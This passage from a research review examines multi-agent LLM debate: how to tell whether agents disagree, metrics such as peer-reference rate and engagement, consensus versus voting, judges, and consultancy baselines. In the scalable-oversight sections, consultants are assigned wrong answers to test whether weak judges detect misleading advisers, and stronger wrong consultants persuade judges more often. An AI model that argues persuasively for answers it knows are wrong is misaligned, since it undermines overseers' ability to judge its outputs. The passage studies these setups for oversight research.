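Other pipelines contain a debate by design. Motger and colleagues describe M-MAD as a system that evaluates a translation along several dimensions. Agents with opposing stances debate each dimension, and another agent combines the results into a final decision. Agents share a subtask only with their opponents in the same dimension. The debate stage can therefore pass the test, although the system as a whole is a pipeline.

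Such a system belongs in a review of multi-agent debate, with a note on which stage qualifies. If M-MAD judges translations better than a single agent does, a score for the whole pipeline doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the debates, from evaluating each dimension separately, or from the way the last agent combines the verdicts.

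## Third test: can the agents disagree, and do they?

Agents can read and answer one another on the same question without disagreeing. Whether such an exchange counts as a debate depends on the definition. A definition may require only that the design permit disagreement, or it may require that the prompts assign opposing stances or that the agents actually disagree.

### Permission, assignment and occurrence

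On the more natural reading of their criteria, Motger and colleagues require only that agents be allowed to disagree, and few designs fail this test. A design would fail if it ordered each agent to adopt the most common answer among its peers, because an agent in the minority could not argue back. A design that merely encourages agreement can still pass. In the friendly instruction, Qian tells committees of models to look for common ground, but they may still disagree if they have "a strong, specific reason". The simulator in *HEDGE* (2026) goes slightly further by making disagreement an explicit option. At each turn, its agents choose among seven actions, including supporting, questioning and refuting, but none is told to disagree.

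Requiring assigned stances would make the definition too narrow. More than half of the approaches that Motger and colleagues reviewed, including the procedure of Du and colleagues, give agents no persona and therefore no stance. The argument for the requirement is that agents that are only allowed to disagree may never do so. Three copies of a model that share a mistake will probably agree on it, whereas an agent told to oppose will at least propose an alternative. A judge who can't work out the answer alone also needs to hear both sides.

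Requiring actual disagreement is closest to the ordinary meaning of "debate". It also matters for any claim about results, since arguing can't have corrected an answer that no agent questioned. But under this requirement, the same system would count as a debate only on the questions where its agents disagreed, so actual disagreement is more useful for describing a run than for classifying a system. A paper can call its system a debate if the design permits disagreement, but it should also report how often the agents disagreed.

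### When the prompts assign the conflict

Unlike the other parts of a persona, a stance fixes the position an agent must defend. An agent with a stubborn persona may defend its answer throughout the debate, but it chose that answer itself.

Designers assign stances in different ways:

- Some give agents opposite verdicts, such as a prosecution that calls a news story fake and a defense that calls it genuine.
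- Some tell one agent to challenge whatever another has written, as a devil's advocate would.
- Some tell one agent to argue for the correct answer and another to argue for the most plausible wrong one. This only works when the designer already knows the answer, so it suits experiments on judges better than systems meant to answer new questions.

In *DOVA* (2026), a system that automates research, a "Bull" agent argues for a proposal and a "Bear" agent argues against it. Each receives all of its opponent's arguments so far, and a final summary lists the Bull's points that the Bear did not effectively rebut.

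Motger and colleagues object that assigned stances can impose conflict on a task that would not naturally produce any. Suppose A and C would both answer 15 when asked for 6 + 18 ÷ 2, but the designer orders A to defend 12. A must then argue for a false answer, perhaps by claiming that arithmetic always goes from left to right, and a judge might believe it. The resulting dispute is not evidence that the question was hard or that the models were unsure.

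A supporter of assigned stances could reply that the conflict tests the answer, and that a correct answer should survive a bad argument. This holds only if the judge can recognize the bad argument or the agent is free to abandon its stance. The objection to assigned stances is also weaker for questions where each side has something true to say, such as whether a city should ban building near the coast.

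One fake-news system in the review limits the damage by having agents swap the prosecution and defense roles between rounds, so no agent argues for only one verdict. Liang and colleagues got worse translations when they told agents to disagree on every point than when they told them that full agreement was unnecessary. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* reports that the placement of agents with differing viewpoints also affects performance, so a paper should state the speaking order along with the stances.

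### Debates that start only when answers differ

Some programs let agents read one another's messages only if their initial answers differ. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a stopping rule with this effect. Its three agents answer independently in the first round, and the run ends as soon as they agree or after five rounds. If all three answer 15, the run stops before any agent has read a peer's message. If they answer 12, 12 and 15, the exchange begins. The same program therefore amounts to independent voting on some questions and debate on others.

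Such a rule can save a lot of computation. When Fan and colleagues compared debate with a single agent's answer, debate did not change whether the answer was right on 67% to 92% of questions, depending on the question set. Differing initial answers suggest that an exchange might change something, and checking for them takes little computation. But if all three agents wrongly answer 12, the rule ends the run before any agent questions the mistake. An agent told to disagree would be most useful in this case.

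Two other programs decide whether to start a debate when only one agent has answered. They don't check for disagreement, so the debate may begin among agents that agree. Fan and colleagues' program starts a debate when a classifier predicts that it would correct the single agent's answer. DOWN, a method they compare with their own, starts one when the model's confidence falls below a threshold.

In *HEDGE*, when an agent refutes or strongly disagrees with a peer during the main debate, the simulator opens a separate dialogue, which lasts until the agents settle on a consistent interpretation or produce an explicit resolution. The program then stores a summary of the outcome and resumes the main debate.

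With selective debate, the size of a reported gain depends on which questions are counted. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and its agents initially differ on 30. If the exchange corrects eight answers and makes two correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by six points over all the questions, but by 20 points over the questions the agents discussed. Hao and colleagues study only questions on which the agents disagreed, so their rates are not comparable with rates from a full test set.

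### Counting mentions of a peer

Researchers can check whether agents disagreed by looking at their answers or their words. *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) lists measures based on answers, such as how often an agent changed its answer and whether its final answer matched one another agent had given earlier. One measure, "Bullied by Other", is described as the share of cases in which peers bullied an agent into changing its answer, but a record of answers can't distinguish bullying from persuasion.

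Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, looks at the words instead. Three agents, each running on a different model, read about a world event and forecast its effect on US inflation over two rounds. The experiment covers 20 events with five random seeds each, which gives 100 matched runs for every protocol. The peer-reference rate is

PRR = (1/N) Σ 1{turn i names a peer and contains a stance word},

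where N is the number of turns and the expression in braces counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The stance words are "agree", "disagree", "challenge" and "support". If two of six turns meet both conditions, the rate is 0.33.

| Protocol | What an agent reads | Turns that can follow a peer message | Peer-reference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-round | Messages already written in the same round | 4 of 6 | 0.320 |
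| Cross-round | All messages from the previous round | 3 of 6 | 0.282 |
| Rank-adaptive cross-round | The same, but a judge sets the order and silences the lowest-ranked agent in round 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.256 |
| No interaction | No peer messages | 0 of 6 | Zero by construction |

The last rate is zero because isolated agents have no peer messages to refer to. A rate above zero in the other protocols therefore shows only that agents sometimes mentioned messages they could read.

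The third column, which follows from the visibility rules, also casts doubt on the ranking of the other three protocols. Zargari Marandi concludes that the within-round protocol produces the most interaction, although its lead over the cross-round protocol was not statistically significant. But the within-round protocol also gives agents the most opportunities to mention a peer. Dividing each protocol's rate by the share of turns with such an opportunity gives about 0.48, 0.56 and 0.64, which reverses the ranking. Agents in these protocols never read replies to their own messages, so even a perfect score would not show an agent defending its position against an objection.

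The word-matching rule also misses some peer references and wrongly counts others. Suppose C writes, "Agent A added before dividing, so its answer of 12 is wrong." This names a peer, rejects its answer and gives a reason, but the rule does not count it because it contains none of the four words. If an agent writes: "Agent B forecasts a rise of 0.2%. Public spending will support demand," the rule counts this as a peer reference, although "support" has nothing to do with Agent B. This second error is a real risk in a study of economics, where "support" is a common word.

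Even without such errors, the rate would not measure disagreement, because it counts "agree" and "disagree" equally. Three agents that wrote "I agree with Agent B" at every opportunity would score as high as three that objected every time. Chun and Ahmed's counts don't depend on the four words, because a language model made them, but they also include agreement.

Zargari Marandi measures convergence separately, as the fall in forecast variance between the two rounds. Agents that never read one another scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the formula counts any rise in variance as zero, so random changes alone produce a positive average. The within-round and cross-round protocols did not score significantly higher than this. The rank-adaptive protocol scored significantly higher, at 0.647, but it silences one agent in the second round. If that agent's forecast is left out of the calculation,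 the variance can fall without any agent changing its forecast.

### Agents that argue and keep their answers

Qian's study measures both what agents say and what they answer in the same debates. The agents debate 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. None of the questions has a correct answer. Committees of two or three members answer independently and then reply to one another for four or five turns. Some committees consist of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some mix three GPT-5.6 models, and some mix models from three developers.

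Each turn comes with a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. The friendly instruction is to seek common ground, and the neutral one adds nothing to the basic prompt. The hostile instruction is for members to look for weaknesses in every position, including their own, and to agree with a position only if they are convinced after trying hard to refute it. The hostile instruction does not assign a stance, because members can still choose what they defend.

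Qian analyzes the debates in five layers:

| Layer | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| A | How much a member says it agrees with the peer message it is answering | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones |
| B | How much agreement an outside model finds in the reply | The same level as the member reported in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
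| C | Whether a member's answer changes after a turn, in two-member debates | A different option in 4.1–5.2% of comparisons |
| D | How probabilities shift for two models that reveal them | Almost no movement in the chosen option, but one model endorsed its earlier reasoning less |
| E | Whether a member's last choice matches its first | The same option in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The ranges in layers A, B and E cover committees of both sizes and all three mixtures of models. The outside model in layer B receives neither the instruction nor the member's own label, so tone affects more than how members label their replies.

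Under neutral instructions, members still reported strong agreement in 64.7–92.4% of replies. A design that merely permits disagreement may therefore produce little of it. Hostile instructions changed this mostly by leading members to add reservations. Members reported strong disagreement in only 9 of 7,797 replies in the whole study. In two-member debates under hostile instructions, copies of one model leaned toward disagreement in 12.0% of replies, compared with 43.7% when the models came from different developers.

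Agents can object to each other's arguments even when they agree on the answer. On the university question, Terra and a model called Inkling both began by completely disagreeing with the statement. Under a hostile instruction, Terra objected to Inkling's claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded the point, and both kept their answers. The comparisons in layer E include debates like this one, so the high share of unchanged choices does not measure how often members resist a peer who holds a different answer.

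Layer D detects changes that a record of answers would miss, because an argument can weaken a model's support for its reasons without changing its choice. Qian showed a model either the peer's argument or neutral filler of similar length, and asked how much it agreed with its own earlier position. The most likely rating from Qwen3.8-27B fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons where the peer had pushed back, and in 1 of 87 where the peer had strongly agreed. Inkling's rating usually stayed at the top in both cases.

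Members rarely changed their answers, and when they did, they mostly conceded explicitly. When a peer leaned toward disagreement and the member then strongly agreed with that peer, the member switched options every time in two of the committee types and 55% of the time in the third, though each figure is based on 20 or fewer turns. In one such case, Inkling argued that Terra had misjudged how people would understand the survey question, and Terra changed its choice.

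In the mixed committees, Qian also tested assigned opposition directly by privately ordering one member, at selected turns, to oppose the conclusion of the message it was answering. Members strongly agreed in 52.3% of these replies without the order, whereas with it every reply leaned toward disagreement or strongly disagreed. The share of the recipients' own replies that leaned toward disagreement also rose, from 25.7% to 76.0%. But the recipients changed their choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the order.

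This partly supports the objection to stances, because a designer can produce a lively dispute on demand, which makes the dispute poor evidence that the agents held different views. But it does not show that stances are useless. Opinion questions have no calculation to check, and an agent that keeps its opinion has not necessarily made a mistake.

### Majority pressure and valid arguments

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can also check whether agents changed their answers in response to good arguments. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses logic puzzles in which each player is a knight, who always tells the truth; a knave, who always lies; or a spy, who may do either. In one puzzle, Rachel and Violet are both knights, and Olivia, a knave, falsely says that exactly one of them is telling the truth.

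Each agent first assigns a role to every player independently. The agents then discuss one player at a time, taking turns to argue, and each may revise its answer for that player before they move on. At the end, the program takes a majority vote on each player's role, and another model breaks ties.

Wu and colleagues propose three marks of an effective debate:

- **Inclusive deliberation:** agents respond to one another's arguments, and a majority does not silence a correct minority.
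- **Rationale over assertion:** agents change their positions because an argument is valid, not because its author sounds confident or has more supporters.
- **Advancement of understanding:** agents correct mistakes by exchanging reasons, beyond what they would achieve by pooling independent guesses.

These marks describe a good debate but would make a poor definition of debate in general. A reviewer would need to know the right answers to classify a system. Worse, the definition would exclude systems whose agents ignored valid arguments, so a review that used it would make debate look more successful than it is.

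The agents often fell short of the first mark. Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. For those that began in a wrong majority, the result depended heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of such cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one team. These reversals were uncommon, but of all the changes Wu and colleagues tracked, they had the strongest positive association with a puzzle's final accuracy. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that models also frequently moved from correct to incorrect answers in response to their peers' reasoning.

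Wu and colleagues had another model rate the soundness of each argument from 1 to 4. Agents that followed highly rated arguments, whether their own or a peer's, ended with the right answer more than 90% of the time. Agents that did not were right less than 55% of the time for all models but one. This fits the second mark, but it is weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks. A sound argument in a logic puzzle usually leads to the right answer, so agents whose positions match sound arguments will usually be right, whether or not a peer convinced them.

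Wu and colleagues called a puzzle chaotic if the agents' initial answers had no clear majority. With factors such as initial accuracy and puzzle size held constant, the final share of correct roles was about 8.5 percentage points higher on chaotic puzzles, but the agents agreed less during the debate. This gives some support to starting debates when answers differ. However, the result is a statistical association in one kind of puzzle, and the experimenters did not assign which debates began with disagreement.

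### Scoring changes of position

Pitre and colleagues want to assess debates on questions that have no correct answer, where agreement might come from good arguments or from one agent dominating the rest. Their framework, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has four measures of the process:

- **Engagement** is how much agents change their positions, weighted by the quality of their reasons.
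- **Responsiveness** is how often they move closer to the rest of the group, with the same weighting.
- **Influence asymmetry** is how far the changes follow a single agent.
- **Balance** is high when disagreement shrinks gradually, and low when it collapses in one round or keeps rising and falling.

Two further measures, both of the outcome, are whether any agent would prefer to change its final position and whether the agents are more satisfied than they were at the start.

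Positions run from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, and a language model gives each message a reasoning score q between 0 and 1. For A agents and T rounds,

engagement = Σ q · |new position − previous position| / (A(T − 1)),

where the sum covers every agent in every round after the first. Suppose two agents discuss a ban on coastal building for two rounds. One moves from −1 to 0 with a reasoning score of 0.8, and the other stays at 1. Engagement is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. If the second agent had written an excellent rebuttal and kept its position, the rebuttal would have added nothing. A low score therefore means that positions hardly moved, even if the agents argued at length, as Qian's committees did.

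Pitre and colleagues tested the measures by deliberately breaking debates. When they told agents not to change their positions, engagement fell by 81%. When they told agents to ignore one another, responsiveness fell by 79%. Each of the other two measures also changed most under the fault it targets. The measures can therefore detect extreme failures, but the engagement result was nearly guaranteed, because agents that never change position must score zero.

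They also showed people pairs of debates and asked which was the better deliberation. The four measures combined matched people's choices in 70% to 75% of pairs, while consensus alone matched them in 51% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. The annotators were told to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are much the same qualities the measures target. The test therefore shows that the measures capture what the annotators looked for, not that these qualities lead to better decisions.

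A test on multiple-choice questions gives more direct evidence on that point. When the initial majority was wrong, debates with high engagement scores reached the right answer in 74% of cases, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. But a wrong majority can only be overturned if some agents change their answers, and such changes raise the engagement score, so part of this difference comes from how the score is defined.

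On such questions, the measure of responsiveness can give an agent credit for abandoning the right answer but none for adopting it. It counts a change only if the new answer has more support among the other agents than the old one. Suppose A and B initially answer 12, and C correctly answers 15. If C switches to 12, it moves from an answer with no other supporters to one with two, so the change counts. If A instead switches to 15, each answer has one supporter among A's peers, so the change does not count. The reasoning score may reduce C's credit, but it can't give A any. C would get credit for A's correction under the measure of influence, so the four scores are safer to read together than one at a time.

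### What a transcript can establish

A reader with access to transcripts can check for disagreement without any of these formulas:

1. Compare the initial answers, to see whether the agents had anything to settle.
2. Look for a message that rejects a specific claim by a peer and gives a reason. The word "disagree" is neither necessary nor sufficient.
3. Check whether the peer responds to that reason or merely restates its answer.
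4. Record each agent's answer before and after, separately from the tone of its messages.

The transcripts should be a random sample, since authors may print their liveliest example. If the prompts assign stances, the second step will nearly always succeed. In that case, the answers the agents gave before receiving their stances are more informative, if the program collected them.

A single clear objection in a transcript shows that a design permits disagreement. Agents may agree in every transcript even when the design permits disagreement, because the questions were easy or the models share the same views. The prompts and the rules about which agent reads what are therefore better evidence for classification than the transcripts.

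A transcript also cannot show why an agent changed its answer, even if A writes "C is right, division comes first" before changing 12 to 15. Agents in the study by Hao and colleagues often changed their answers even when they had no peer messages to read.

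## How the exchange ends: consensus, vote or judge

After the last round, the program has to turn several messages into one answer. If the definition of debate required consensus at this point, it would exclude the system of Liang and colleagues. Requiring a judge would exclude the systems of Du and Chan.

There is also a more general reason to leave the ending out of the definition. Suppose A, B and C have finished arguing. One researcher counts the three answers in the transcript, and another gives the same transcript to a judge. The agents did the same thing in both cases, so it would be odd to call only one a debate.

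A reader should still record how the exchange ends, because some rules for choosing the final answer also determine when the agents stop. A rule that stops them early may end the exchange before they can reply to each other.

### Who decides, and by what rule

For each ending, Motger and colleagues record who has the authority to decide and which rule they use. The same ending can therefore involve both a judge and a majority vote. In Auto-Arena, for example, a committee of judges decides by majority vote.

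| Who decides | Share of 151 approaches |
|---|---|
| The debaters together | 52.3% |
| A judge | 39.1% |
| The debaters, with a judge if they tie or fail to agree | 4.0% |
| Other, such as the system's user | 4.6% |

| Rule for deciding | Share of the 97 approaches that formalize one |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.4% |
| Consensus | 20.6% |
| A judge's evaluation of the arguments | 13.4% |
| Scores or rankings | 10.3% |
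| Weighted vote | 5.2% |
| Average of numerical answers | 4.1% |

The two sets of percentages have different bases, so the 45 approaches that use majority voting are 46.4% of the 97 with a formalized rule but only about 30% of all 151. The second table also understates how common judges are. About 59 approaches have a judge, but only 13 are listed under the evaluation of arguments. The rest either use a different rule, such as scoring, or are among the 54 approaches with no formalized rule.

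### What counts as consensus

Tillmann defines consensus as no one disagreeing with a proposed solution or, better still, everyone explicitly agreeing. Tillmann also warns that the meanings of consensus and majority voting may differ between papers.

Some papers use "consensus" for agreement that falls short of unanimity. In *Voting or Consensus?*, "majority consensus" means that more than 50% of the agents agree, and "supermajority consensus" means more than 66%. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) also counts 66% agreement as a form of consensus. In a group of three, two agents make up 66.7%, so their agreement meets both thresholds. Only unanimity, the strictest version, is consensus in Tillmann's sense.

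Papers also detect agreement in different ways. In *Voting or Consensus?*, each agent states whether it agrees with the previous message. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026), the program compares the agents' answers. Under this method, two agents that both answer 15 count as agreeing even if their reasons are incompatible, and a single answer in an invalid format prevents unanimity.

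#### One set of messages, several results

Suppose A and B answer 12 in the last round, and C answers 15. C has explained that division comes before addition, and neither A nor B has responded to that point. Each agent also rates its confidence from 1 to 5, with A and B giving 3 and C giving 5.

| Ending | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12 |
| "Majority consensus" | 12 |
| Consensus of all three | No answer yet |
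| Highest average confidence | 15 |
| A judge who follows C's argument | 15 |
| A judge who sides with the larger group | 12 |

Under a consensus rule, the program may run another round, in which C might give way or A and B might correct themselves. If it has reached its limit on rounds, it needs a fallback. Bilgin and colleagues take the majority answer, which would be 12. A paper might then list 12 as the result of its consensus method, although the agents never reached a consensus. Papers that use a consensus rule with a fallback should report how often the agents agreed and how often the program used the fallback.

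#### Measuring how divided the agents are

Bilgin and colleagues also propose a rule based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. If a share pᵢ of the agents supports answer i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

It is 0 when all the agents agree and rises as they split. The debate stops when H falls below

θ = H_max (1 − e^(−0.14n)),

where n is the number of agents and H_max is the entropy of an even split over all the options. The program then returns the answer with the most support.

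With four options, H_max is 2. For three agents, the threshold is about 0.69 and a two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92, so the debate continues until all three agree or time runs out. For seven agents, the threshold is about 1.25 and a four-to-three split has an entropy of 0.99, so the debate stops even though three agents disagree with the majority. The authors say that low entropy indicates convergence, but in a group of seven it may indicate only a bare majority.

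### Do votes or consensus give better answers?

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg and colleagues compared three consensus rules with four voting rules. In most of the experiments, three copies of Llama 3 8B discussed each question, each with a different expert persona. Under the consensus rules, they talked until enough of them agreed. Under the voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted, with another round of discussion after a tie. Discussions could last at most five rounds.

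Each agent had one vote in simple voting, ranked the solutions in ranked voting, and divided up to 25 points among them in cumulative voting. In approval voting, agents could vote for as many solutions as they liked. They often voted for all of them, and 59% of the approval voting runs produced no decision, so the averages below exclude this method.

| Task | Voting | Consensus | One agent reasoning step by step |
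|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 51.7 | 54.0 | 53.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, harder exam questions | 31.1 | 36.0 | 32.2 |
| GPQA, questions that are hard to look up | 29.7 | 31.0 | 29.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension | 56.7 | 43.6 | 53.8 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning in several steps | 58.6 | 58.4 | 55.5 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 54.8 | 28.4 | 29.5 |

The scores are accuracy in percent, except for SQuAD 2.0, which uses F1. Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus is better for knowledge (the first three tasks) by 2.8 points on average, and that voting is better for reasoning (the last three) by 13.2 points. But the reasoning average combines a gap of 26.4 points on the murder mysteries with one of 0.2 on StrategyQA. The results support voting on the murder mysteries and SQuAD 2.0 more than they support a general rule about reasoning. Even on SQuAD 2.0, consensus worked better for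 questions with no answer in the text.

The paper says that only the decision protocol varied, but the protocol also affected how long the agents talked. Voting runs averaged 3.38 rounds and consensus runs averaged 1.42. At least 58% of the consensus runs must therefore have ended in round 1, when no agent had written twice, so most stopped before anyone could reply to a response.

The agents may have agreed quickly partly because the first agent normally wrote a draft and the others improved it without proposing their own answers. When Kaesberg and colleagues made every agent write its own draft first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points across the seven rules. The comparison between voting and consensus is useful for choosing a whole procedure, but it can't show which rule would pick better answers from the same discussion.

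#### A comparison on legal questions

*L-MAD* reports a similar comparison on 264 yes-or-no questions about Japanese law. In one question, the agents must decide whether an article of law allows a guardian to cancel an adult ward's purchase of daily necessities. The correct answer is no, because the article allows the ward's transactions to be canceled except for such purchases.

The debate again used three agents with expert personas. The consensus rule required unanimity, with a supermajority as the fallback, and the voting rule used rankings after a fixed number of rounds. The table gives average accuracy over three years of questions, along with self-consistency over three answers from a single model.

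| Model | Consensus | Voting | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.5% | 84.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.6% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 64.5% | 68.5% | 73.1% |

The paper concludes that consensus suits larger models, which can evaluate one another's arguments, and that voting protects smaller models from agreeing too soon. That is plausible, but the paper tested only two models of each size, and the gaps of two to four points are not much larger than the variation between runs. For two of the four models, self-consistency did better than either kind of debate.

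The counting rules probably explain little of the difference. When three agents choose between yes and no, at least two of them will give the same answer. A unanimous group and the supermajority fallback both return that answer, and so does a ranked vote if each agent ranks its own last answer first. The rules would normally agree if the program applied them to the same final answers, so the difference more likely comes from how long the agents talk and the instructions in their prompts.

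#### Several endings for the same debates

Bilgin and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the ending rule, because they applied their rules to the same debates. They used 100 questions from each of four datasets and ran every setting five times. With three copies of Phi-4-mini, a small model, MMLU accuracy was 60.4% under a majority rule and 60.6% under unanimity. With three copies of Llama-3.1 8B, the largest gap between the two rules was 3.8 points, in favor of the majority rule on StrategyQA.

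Different decision rules can stop a debate at different times. The majority rule ends it after any round in which one answer has a majority. If three agents all give valid answers to a yes-or-no question, the debate therefore ends after round 1. The agents take turns, so the later ones have read the earlier answers, but no agent has had a second turn in which to reply. Anyone classifying such a system has to check the stopping rule as well as the stated limit of five rounds.

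These results give no general ranking of voting and consensus. Tillmann cites Arrow's impossibility theorem as a theoretical reason not to expect one. It states that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a certain set of reasonable conditions. But the theorem is about preferences. When a question has a correct answer, the agents' answers are evidence of what it is, and one rule may well find it more often than another without contradicting the theorem.

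### Is a judge necessary?

The early papers showed that a judge is essential to debate for oversight but optional in debate for answers. If an oversight study replaced the judge with a vote among the debaters, it would show which answer the stronger models prefer, but not whether a weaker judge can supervise them.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explicitly distinguish judged debate from multi-agent "debate" (their quotation marks), in which agents discuss a question in turn and then take a majority vote. They cite both Du and Liang as examples of the latter, although Liang's system has a judge and no majority vote.

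When agents debate to reach an answer, a judge may still be useful if they can't agree. Tillmann describes a 2023 system by Xiong and colleagues that accepts any consensus and otherwise uses either a vote or a judge. The judge did better than the vote.

### Consultancy: an adviser without an opponent

In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and responds to a weaker judge's questions, and the judge then decides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits Michael and colleagues with introducing consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate. Consultancy is not itself a debate because only one participant argues for an answer, even though text may pass in both directions.

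Experiments compare debate with consultancy, which keeps the expert but removes the opponent. Debate gives the judge both expert information and an opponent's criticism, so comparing it with an unaided judge would measure their combined effect. Any advantage debate has over consultancy should come from having an opponent.

In the original version of consultancy, the experimenters assign the consultant's answer, which is wrong half the time. Suppose a model would answer 80% of questions correctly on its own, and the judge believes everything it says. The judge would then be right 50% of the time with assigned answers and 80% of the time if the consultant chose its own. Debate's measured advantage over consultancy could therefore be 30 percentage points larger with assigned answers, even if the debates were identical.

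Consultants are assigned wrong answers because oversight is meant to work even when an adviser is trying to mislead, and a consultant that always gives its honest answer doesn't test that. But readers need to know whether the consultant was assigned its answer or chose it. Researchers call the setup open consultancy when the consultant chooses.

#### The 2024 experiments and their successors

In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, and debate did better than consultancy on questions about it. Elasky and colleagues reported the same year that this advantage shrinks when the judge can also see the passage. Some of the benefit may therefore come from debaters quoting useful evidence rather than from the judge getting better at checking arguments.

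Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images, using weak models to judge strong ones. They found smaller gains over consultancy. In one version, one debater chose its position and the other had to oppose it.

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, both studies found that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Stronger consultants are more persuasive even when they are wrong, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another 2024 result in which judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate.

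Elasky and colleagues do not assign answers. A proposer solves a programming or logic problem and argues for its solution. A critic reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker judge that can see the problem and the solution then decides whether the solution is correct. The consultancy version has no critic.

Debate improved the judges' macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of debater and judge models tested, and made no measurable difference in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. One of these judges did its own checks in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts under consultancy, but in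 only 16% to 31% when there was a critic.

Elasky and colleagues also removed the later speeches, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement. For the three pairs that improved, the judge's verdicts matched those after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This shortened version fails the test of two-way messages because the critic reads the proposer's solution but the proposer never answers. Almost all of the benefit came from one-way criticism shown to a judge. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which the study did not test.

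Another comparison is double consultancy, in which two experts write their arguments without reading each other's and the judge receives both. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses it as a baseline for two kinds of exchange, one in which the experts defend fixed, opposing positions and one in which they try to resolve their disagreement together. Because the judge hears from two experts in all three setups, double consultancy is a better control than single consultancy for the effect of the experts' replies. The second kind of exchange also shows that experts in front of a judge need not be opponents.

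The benefit to the judge varies in other recent work:

- In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% in one setting. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though this drop was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.
- In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those with skeptical prior beliefs, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy. The final scores differ by 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and more than half of that gap was there at the start.

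### When the judge supplies the gain

If a system performs better with a judge, some of the gain that a paper attributes to debate may come from the judge. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) reports enough figures to separate the two effects. Its agents read stories about people from 75 countries and decide whether the behavior fits local etiquette, answering yes, no or neither.

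Two small models answer separately, comment on each other's answers and then give final answers. If the final answers differ, a larger judge model, Gemma-2 27B, reads the debate and decides. Across 21 pairs of debaters, reported accuracy rises from 63.7% before the judge decides to 76.3% after.

This looks like a gain of 12.6 points from the judge, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The 63.7% counts a question only if both debaters end with the right answer. When one is right and the other wrong, the question counts as a failure, although the system has a correct answer available. Other figures in the paper give a fairer comparison:

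| Way of getting an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One of the small models before the debate | About 67% |
| One debater's final answer, chosen at random | 71.8% |
| The debaters' shared answer, or the judge's decision if they differ | 76.3% |
| The right debater's answer whenever either is right | 79.8% |
| The judge model answering alone | 79.2% |

Accuracy rises by almost five points over a single small model before the judge steps in, and by another 4.5 points once the judge settles the disagreements. About half of the total gain therefore comes from the judge. The debaters' half may also partly reflect a second attempt at the question, so attributing the whole gain to debate would overstate its effect.

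The judge model would also have done better by answering every question itself, since only two of the 21 pairs beat the 79.2% it scored alone. Ki and colleagues stress that debate lets small models perform about as well as the much larger one, but this comparison is fair only for the debaters' own answers, because the full system includes the larger model. The best argument for the combined system is that it uses the larger model less, calling it only when the debaters disagree.

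A judge also made a large difference in the debates of Bilgin and colleagues. GPT-5-mini scored each agent's argument on eight qualities, including factual accuracy, logic and the handling of counterarguments. If the agents disagreed after round 1, the program found the answer with the highest average score, and repeated this after round 2. If the same answer came first both times, the program accepted it. Otherwise, it used a majority vote.

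Three Phi-4-mini agents reached 67.2% accuracy on MMLU when a GPT-5-mini judge decided the outcome by scoring factual accuracy, compared with about 60% under the majority and unanimity rules. The agents' arguments came from the same debates, so the extra seven points must come from how the outcome was decided. GPT-5-mini is a much stronger model than the debaters, and scoring factual accuracy lets it apply its own knowledge. A paper that uses a judge like this should report the judge's accuracy when it answers the questions alone, and the accuracy of a simple vote on the same final answers.

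## Control runs: separating what peers add from the effect of asking again

A strong judge, pooled answers and extra attempts can raise a debate's score even if the exchange between the debaters adds nothing. To measure what the peer messages contribute, experimenters need control runs that keep these features but leave out the messages.

### What each control leaves out

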